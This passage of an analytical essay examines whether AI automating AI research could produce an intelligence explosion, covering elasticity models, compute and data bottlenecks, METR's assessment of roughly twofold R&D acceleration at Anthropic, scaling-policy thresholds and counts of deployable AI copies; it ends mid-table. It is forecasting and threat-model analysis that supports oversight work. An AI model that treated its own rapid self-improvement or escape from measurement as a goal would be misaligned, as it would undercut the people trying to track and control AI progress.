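The two cases look similar at first. The second doubling takes 10 months in the first case and 14 in the second, a difference that is easy to miss in noisy data. But ten doublings take less than six years in the first case and about twenty in the second. If the total stayed at 1.2 forever, efficiency would reach infinity after 7.7 years, which would be an explosion in the strict sense.

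In reality, b should rise as AI becomes able to do more of the research. Suppose it starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 with each doubling, while people and computers stay fixed. These numbers are also invented.

| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total elasticity | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
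| Months taken | 12 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.0 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 5.2 |

The regime changes when the total passes one, but capability doesn't jump there. Progress is slowest at that point and doesn't return to the pace of the first doubling until the sixth. Someone who watched only the speed of progress would notice the change years late. At a real company, growing staff and computing power would make the change even harder to notice, because they can keep progress fast while the total is still below one.

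### Before and after full automation

The condition does not include full automation, so AI can take over all of the research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, as in the toy model's fizzle. Progress could still be fast. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling after full automation takes a month and each later one takes 35 per cent longer, but AI software still becomes about 30 times better in just under a year.

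Acceleration could also begin while people still do some of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a technology that both gets more research out of each computer and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so the human-only ones limit total output. Suppose each doubling of the technology halves the human-only share. The same people can then concentrate on half as many tasks, and if AI is plentiful, they get at least twice as much research done. The share can keep halving without ever reaching zero, so the feedback can be strong even though research always needs some people.

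An early acceleration may not last, though. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because they think AI will help with some parts of model training much more than others. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each account for half the cost of training a model, even unlimited improvement can't cut the total cost by more than half. Other improvements also have low limits. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

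Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggests that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. It could become self-sustaining before full automation, after it, or never, and that point has no fixed relation to the ability of a human researcher.

### Will computing power run out?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold while the number of computers stayed the same, most of the new researchers might just wait for a turn to use them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

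*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily researchers' thinking can replace experiments, which need computing power. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the companies used about 2.6 per cent more of it per employee for each one per cent fall in its relative price. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well above one, so researchers and computing power look like good substitutes.

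The result reverses if researchers need experiments near the size of the best current models. Those models have grown so fast that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of −0.10 here. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

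The reversal comes from interpreting the same spending in two ways. Wages took up a shrinking share of research budgets. If computing power is the relevant input, companies shifted spending toward something that was getting cheaper, which suggests they could easily substitute it for labor. If large experiments are the relevant input, companies shifted spending toward something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't manage without it.

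If the inputs are good substitutes, an explosion in the strict sense can happen as long as research doesn't get harder too quickly, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If the inputs are complements, it can happen only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing that year and final training runs only 10 per cent. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the results wouldn't change, but if the true ratio changed over time, both could be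 wrong. The second would be affected most, since a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements rather than substitutes, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently.

Forethought's main reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model as large as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But the same algorithms would let the company train a better leading model on its existing machines. If only experiments near the size of the leading model are informative, the company still can't run more of them than before.

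A better reply is that large experiments may not be necessary. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. They could also save computing power by finding bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it as soon as the result is clear, or working on things like prompting that need little computing power.

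Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This suggests that many more researchers could speed it up a lot. The inference is weak, because losing researchers would also slow progress if a complementary input limited how much extra researchers could add. A restaurant that loses nine of its ten cooks will struggle, but ninety extra cooks won't help much if it has only one stove.

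Past progress in algorithms may have depended on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold a year at small ones. If new algorithms help only on ever larger machines, progress would eventually stop if the stock of machines stayed fixed. But researchers may have developed algorithms for large machines because they expected to have large machines. With a fixed stock, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of it.

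The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. A computing bottleneck would therefore limit AI progress to what the supply of chips allows, but wouldn't stop it. That would still rule out the fastest scenarios, since chip factories take years to build.

### Data, judgement and training time

AI developers have relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that, on current trends, new text will appear too slowly after 2028 for AI to keep improving even at today's pace. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results quickly. This is partly true of AI research too, since an AI can change a training method and measure whether it works better. A computer often can't quickly check results in biology, because many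 of the experiments take place in the physical world.

Forethought replies that an explosion doesn't depend on a growing supply of data, because software progress means getting the same capabilities from less computing power and less data. That is true by definition, but it doesn't settle whether such progress can continue when the supply of data stops growing. One researcher whom Cunningham and colleagues cite argues that most of what people have counted as algorithmic progress came from better data.

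Research judgement, which AI researchers often call taste, is the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. If people still have to supply it, they limit how much AI can speed up research, as Amdahl's law describes. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while the returns to human labour fell much more slowly. This is consistent with AI finding the easy improvements but not the harder ones. However, the experiment covered only one task, and the agents' results come from a single run. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI already predicts more accurately than experts which research ideas will work, so AI doesn't seem permanently unable to supply this judgement.

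New models also take time to train, currently three months or more for some of the largest. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could make training three times as fast and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, although nobody knows how much improvement is possible that way.

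### How much progress in how little time?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined gains from better software and more computing power in a typical recent year. They attribute half of those gains to software. Their model holds computing power fixed, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

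One analysis assumes that AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much labour, but limited computing power and duplicated effort reduce the gain. The best guess is that software progress would become 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. After that, progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below, where r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

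They estimate r by starting from a measured value and adjusting it step by step.

| Step | r |
| --- | --- |
| Measured for the training efficiency of image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
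| Improvements get harder to find by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are educated guesses, and the final value of r is close enough to one that any of them could reverse the conclusion. Without the adjustment for improvements after training, for example, r would be about 0.8 and progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6. Chan and colleagues cite a separate analysis with central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At those values, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else got in the way.

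In Davidson and Houlden's model, an r of 1.2 produces very little acceleration, even though it is 20 per cent above 1. Their middle values correspond to an elasticity of 0.75 from the direct effect of existing software and 0.3 from the loop through AI's research, for a total of 1.05. Each doubling then takes 97 per cent as long as the last. The value of r also falls as software approaches its limits. With every parameter at its middle value, software's doubling time drops from about 11 days to about 10 and then starts to rise.

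This run of the model still produces a little over three years of progress in the first year. But nearly all of the speed comes from the initial eightfold boost, and the feedback makes progress only about a sixth faster at its peak. In the middle case, the abrupt change comes from the sudden 900-fold increase in research labour, while the feedback keeps progress from slowing down too soon. The feedback matters much more in the upper part of the range, where r is 2 or 3.

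The boost might arrive gradually, because weaker systems would already have sped up research and found many of the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden's main conclusion held when they tested a version in which AI's contribution starts at 10 per cent and grows over five years, and also when they made training runs shorter as progress sped up.

Two other assumptions matter more. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power at exactly one, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If it were well below one, extra labour would soon add very little. The model also assumes that software can improve between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold before reaching its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate this range by comparing AI with the human brain, which learns from much less computation than AI needs, and then guessing how far an ideal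 learner could outdo the brain. They call this a massive uncertainty, and the largest historical gain in training efficiency they could find was about a hundredfold.

### The time between generations

The equations in all these models treat feedback as continuous, as if each small discovery immediately helped with the next. In practice, each improvement to AI has to go through a cycle of design, training and testing before it can contribute to further improvements. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether an explosion in the strict sense is possible.

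If every generation of AI takes three months, a year contains only four, so capability is still finite at the end of the year, however large each improvement is. To reach infinity in a finite time, AI would have to go through infinitely many generations, and the time each one takes would have to shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI then runs twice as fast and finishes the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take four years in total.

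Real loops can't shrink to nothing. If no generation could take less than a month, the generations in Solomonoff's process would stop getting shorter when they reached that limit. Speed would then double every month, about a 4,000-fold increase every year. Ord thinks a pattern like this is plausible for AI. Growth would climb from its human pace to a much higher one as the loop gets shorter, stay there for a while, and then slow as AI approaches some limit on its abilities. Growth that keeps accelerating without heading to infinity was a rare special case in the earlier equations, but it is the normal form of an explosion when loops are realistic.

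Ord's argument also limits what we can learn from measuring elasticities. A total elasticity above one this year is some evidence that an explosion is under way, but the outcome depends on how the elasticity and the generation time change later. Rising growth rates aren't proof either. If a measure of AI grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, its growth accelerates but it never reaches infinity.

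The choice of measure can also mislead. If the average time an AI works before making a mistake goes to infinity, the AI has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task, but its intelligence is not necessarily unlimited. It might still be unable to learn a new job. Ord makes the same point about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take humans.

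Ord thinks fast AI research could still be dangerous without an explosion in the strict sense. If AI made research ten times as fast as people could manage alone, and that ratio held, each year would bring a decade of human-paced progress. This could happen even with a total elasticity below one.

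## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI has already sped up research at Anthropic, probably by a factor of about two. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks from mid-August 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw scores for unreleased models but never tried the models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

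METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if a program or a language model can grade the result. Most of the METR team agreed with the estimate.

### Two years of progress in one

Most of the evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The comparison included unreleased models, which METR dated by when most Anthropic employees got access.

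| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before, according to a METR report described in Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

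The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because benchmark scores have a ceiling. When a model goes from 90 to 95 per cent on a test, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the last questions are than the rest. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data can't show which of them is right.

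METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean the real acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which could make the comparison misleading.

A single jump could also raise the average pace for a year. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was one step up when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and no other change. Test scores from newer internal models make that hard to believe and a lasting increase in pace more likely. But the faster pace has lasted only a year, and Anthropic's progress just before it may have been unusually slow.

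AI capabilities have also accelerated before for other reasons. Epoch AI found strong evidence of an acceleration in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Faster progress alone therefore does not show that AI is speeding up its own development.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI's help.

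That 80 per cent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic staff disagree about the causes. One researcher told METR that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done, and that people try far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting details "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it might not have settled whether the estimate was right, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

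METR also disclosed that one member of its team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer before or during the work's publication. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution. The finding that progress on benchmarks sped up seems fairly solid, but the 80 per cent figure deserves much less confidence.

### A threshold for pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety commitments to what its models can do, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the cause is plausibly AI automating research rather than faster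 growth in computing power or other inputs.

The policy's threshold marks a change in the rate of progress, so it is separate from the research-automation threshold. Neither of its conditions requires AI to match a human researcher, and Anthropic could meet both while people still chose every research direction. AI could also become able to do everything Anthropic's researchers do without both conditions being met, if it cost too much to run or if a shortage of computers held research back.

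METR had raised this point in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but objected that the report left out how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR also thought that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

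In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. By then, its models were writing a large majority of the code that went into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version of the August report was less certain that the speedup was below twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

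No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording suggested a clearer answer than Anthropic had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

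Anthropic then changed its position within days. In its filing to sell shares to the public, it said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and it gives less information about the present than METR's assessment does.

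Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That may well be right, but METR compared the new pace with an average over nineteen months, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. That rate could be higher than the average. If it was 20 per cent higher, a doubling by METR's measure would count as only about a 1.7-fold increase under the policy.

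### Can AI do the research itself?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. Running a research project takes skill at tasks with clear answers, but it also requires deciding what to try next, which a program can't easily grade. This may be why AI agents' gains levelled off much sooner than people's in METR's experiment on training a small language model.

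Research can speed up a lot even if AI contributes no good ideas. If a researcher works 250 days a year and spends three days on each idea, two writing the code and one choosing the idea and interpreting the results, they can test about 83 ideas a year. If AI cuts the coding to a fifth of a day, each idea takes 1.2 days and the researcher can test about 208. If one idea in twenty works, the researcher finds about ten improvements a year instead of four.

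In this example, AI makes research two and a half times as fast, and a person still supplies all the judgement. The numbers are invented, but Anthropic's researcher described the same mechanism to METR. By Amdahl's law, the researcher in the example can never test more than 250 ideas a year, three times the original number, as long as each idea needs a day of human attention. The gain also depends on having enough computers to run the extra experiments.

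METR reports that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So AI began speeding up AI research before it reached human level. Some of the work slowing researchers down was work AI could already do well, and AI took over enough of it to raise the pace.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

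A doubling of the pace could be the start of a self-sustaining acceleration or a large gain that fades as improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues tried to tell which by estimating values for their condition that the total elasticity must exceed one, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9 per cent more productive since the launch of coding agents.

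These gains compound. Over ten points, a gain of 9 per cent per point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, while 15 per cent makes it about 4 times as productive. The size of a point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI halved it, the two figures would become about 4 and 7 per cent, but the feedback through AI's own research would still be at about 60 per cent of the required strength.

The 15 per cent threshold depends on uncertain estimates of how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much a better algorithm raises the index. The 9 per cent figure is even less reliable, because it comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The table shows how much the result depends on those reports, assuming for illustration that the index rose by 20 points over the period.

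| Speed-up in research over 20 points | 2 times | 5.6 times | 12 times | 16.4 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain per point | 3.5% | 9% | 13% | 15% |

Anthropic staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. On average, they said it made them about 12 times as fast in October 2026. Taken at face value, that would mean 13 per cent per index point in this example, just below the threshold. If the index had risen by only 15 points, the figure would be 18 per cent, well above the threshold.

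There are good reasons to doubt such polls. When an earlier survey suggested that Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Brinsa reports that METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence. People may also report how much faster they finish a task they gave to AI, and forget the time they spend waiting for experiments or deciding what to do next.

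The 9 per cent figure is compatible with METR's finding. It assumes fixed staff and computing power, whereas Anthropic was adding both. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute kept growing at its usual rate, and AI's help added to the effect of that growth. Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that the return per point has been rising, so an average since the launch of coding agents may understate the current value. They published their estimate in September, before METR's assessment.

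### From a doubling to superintelligence?

Cotra draws a much more dramatic conclusion from METR's assessment. If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, Cotra argues, it must be making researchers far more than twice as fast, because their work is only one of the inputs.

Cotra reasons that capability depends on both training compute and the quality of the algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the progress and the contribution from compute stays the same, the contribution from algorithms has to triple for total progress to double, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. She allows a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

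Finding better algorithms requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making progress two to three times as fast with the same experimental compute then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so this labour multiplier has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the multiplier needed at present is about ten. She compares this to a time warp in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside.

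The figure of ten is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, which Cotra finds surprising and encouraging for the estimate. However, the agreement is weak evidence because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour's exponent were two-thirds instead of a half, the range of four to nine would become roughly three to five. With an exponent of one-third, it would be 8 to 27. If the true acceleration is METR's lower figure of 1.4, algorithms need to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which takes about 3.2 times as much labour.

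In July, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, had inferred from the growth in Anthropic's code output that AI had plausibly more than doubled researchers' productivity. He guessed that research overall would become twice as fast once AI had multiplied their productivity by about 3.5. This is close to Cotra's square-root rule without her first step, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. Kwa listed several reasons code output could be misleading, including that AI may write longer code than people do for the same purpose and that much of the extra code may be of little value. Others at METR disagreed with his analysis.

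Cotra's extrapolation assumes that AI's acceleration of research compounds. Better AI speeds up researchers, who build better AI sooner, which speeds them up again. If this continues on its present course, Cotra writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

A simple case shows why compounding has such a large effect. Suppose the pace of progress doubles each time Anthropic makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. After the first doubling, the same amount of progress takes one year, then six months, and so on, as in Solomonoff's example. In practice, the time between generations of AI can't shrink to zero, but even the first few doublings would bring enormous progress.

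The weak point is the assumption that the pace keeps doubling, which requires feedback that is stronger than self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration suggests that the feedback isn't that strong yet. The result also depends on attributing most of the past year's acceleration to AI, although METR thinks other factors mattered a good deal at the start. Acceleration on well-specified tasks also might not carry over to research that is harder to define and grade.

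Some evidence favours the faster forecast. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Forecasters had also been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's extrapolation is somewhat slower than Cotra's, but both depend on the assumption that the last parts of research will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

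### What AI researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about where automation would lead. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of this acceleration. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then at AI research.

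Field and colleagues divide this path into three stages. AI first speeds up researchers but still needs their oversight, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally carries out whole research cycles alone. METR's description of Anthropic a year later seems to fall between the first and second stages.

The researchers agreed much less about what happens after AI can work alone. Those at leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Company researchers may have seen evidence that outsiders hadn't, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join such companies. Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

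That proportion probably overstates the concern among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most of those who agreed to take part had published on related subjects, attended related workshops or been found through the authors' contacts. The interviews are better evidence of which outcomes informed people consider possible than of how common each view is.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about deployment, half expected companies to keep models internal if they can do AI research, and a fifth expected companies to release them. If the larger group is right, tests of public models will increasingly leave out the systems that matter most for the feedback loop.

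### What would show the loop getting stronger?

Benchmarks are becoming less useful for this purpose. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the best of Anthropic's task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and used its own tests only as a supplement (METR, 2026).

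Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the rate at which their algorithms are becoming more efficient. This rate would be more informative than benchmark scores, which also rise when a company trains a larger model. If the rate increased while staff and experimental compute grew no faster than before, AI's contribution would be the most likely explanation.

They also want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models. If experiments took up a growing share because researchers were waiting for computers, more AI labour would soon add little. Third, they want direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. A count of advances would have to weight them by importance. Otherwise, thousands of minor fixes could make AI's share look large even if people were still making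 every important advance.

Companies could improve on staff polls by giving similar research tasks to teams with the newest model and teams with the previous one. Anthropic could do this during the 14 days it now plans to wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Repeating the comparison over several generations would show whether each point of capability adds more to research than the last. If the gain per point rose from 9 per cent to 12 and then to 15, the company could see the feedback approaching the self-sustaining level while economic statistics still looked normal.

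## From a capable system to wide use

Running a copy of an AI model takes much less computing power than training it, so the first AI that can replace a worker could soon be one of millions. Some people therefore expect deployment to make human level an abrupt threshold even if AI's abilities rise smoothly. Similarly, Anthropic said in a statement about the 2025 AI summit in Paris that it expected AI to resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

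### How many copies?

In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) first calculated how many tokens, or word fragments, GPT-5 could produce in a day. They estimated that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. Using these figures and statistics on ChatGPT use, they arrived at about 19 trillion tokens a day.

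Converting tokens into workers is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would be a day's thinking for about 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. By that measure, it was doing the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks GPT-5 could do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

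These digital workers are much cheaper than human ones. At $10 per million tokens, GPT-5 did an hour of a programmer's work for $1 to $10, while a programmer might earn $50 to $100. The 19 trillion tokens would cost $190 million at that price, or about $27 a day for each of the 7 million workers. By contrast, a training run that occupied all 480,000 chips for 100 days would use as much computing power as one digital worker would in almost two million years.

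The number of chips has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about four times as many as a year earlier. If OpenAI still used 44 per cent of them to run models, as Denain and his co-authors assumed, the same method gives about 11 million workers. Another fourfold increase in 2026 would bring this to about 44 million, though newer models may use more tokens for each task, which would lower the number.

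Millions of AI copies would far outnumber the roughly 10,000 employees of the leading AI companies, but could still be fewer than the white-collar jobs in the US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports about 32 million such jobs.

| | Low end | Median | High end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital workers | 400,000 | 7 million | 300 million |
| For each employee of a leading AI company | 40 | 700 | 30,000 |
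| For each US white-collar job | 0.01 | 0.2 | 9 |

Even the low estimate would mean enough copies to transform AI research, if they were as good as human researchers. But the median is tiny next to the world's workforce of about 3.5 billion. Running digital workers on every AI chip operating at the end of 2025 would have produced about 230 million of them. The stock of AI chips roughly tripled that year, and at that rate the number of digital workers would match the human workforce in about two and a half years.

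Carl Shulman considered a much more capable system in his interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Factories were already making tens of millions of advanced chips a year, and he imagined each chip running an AI that had no major weaknesses, worked all 168 hours of the week, and knew its field better than any human. Each might then do the work of 40 or more of today's researchers, so a workforce of tens of thousands would become one of hundreds of millions. Shulman concluded that an intelligence explosion has to start with something weaker. If he is right, the ability to copy AI workers is a reason to expect the abrupt change before AI matches humans at everything.

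### What do the copies replace?

Almost any program is expensive to write and cheap to copy, yet new programs rarely cause a jump in anything important. Like the audio player in the example from AI Impacts, most of them replace something almost as good. People gain little by switching, so they also switch slowly.

The same reasoning applies to AI workers. If a company runs 7 million copies of a system whose work is worth $9 an hour and replaces them all with copies of one whose work is worth $10, the hourly value rises from $63 million to $70 million, or 11 per cent, the same as for a single copy. Copying makes the gain larger in dollars but doesn't make it more sudden. If an AI as good as a human appeared when computers were running nothing like it, it would spread quickly and cause a discontinuity, but as AI Impacts notes, such an AI would already be a jump in ability.

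AI Impacts gives the same answer to a version of the argument based on computing power. Finding a good design for an AI takes more computing power than training it, and training takes more than running it. Whoever has enough computing power for the search could therefore run vast numbers of copies. But those copies would again replace slightly worse software. AI Impacts is less confident here, and thinks it may have missed a stronger form of the argument.

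One weakness of this reply is that many AI chips are not running AI workers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Companies used other chips for tasks such as choosing which advertisements and posts to show people. If AI workers became much more profitable than other uses, the owners of these chips could switch them over. That could multiply the number of AI workers a few times over, a far smaller increase than going from one worker to millions.

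### When the earlier system could not do the job

The audio-player argument doesn't work when a slightly worse system is useless. Infante's *When will AI transform the economy?* models a firm that translates books of 5,000 sentences. A human translator takes 300 hours and costs $18,000 per book. Machine translation costs almost nothing, but the firm must either have a translator check it, which takes 100 hours plus the time to redo the wrong sentences, or publish it unchecked and lose $50 in future business for every mistake.

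The table shows the firm's cheapest option as the machine improves, assuming that redoing a sentence takes as long as translating it from scratch.

| Sentences the machine gets right | 30% | 50% | 90% | 97% | 98% | 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
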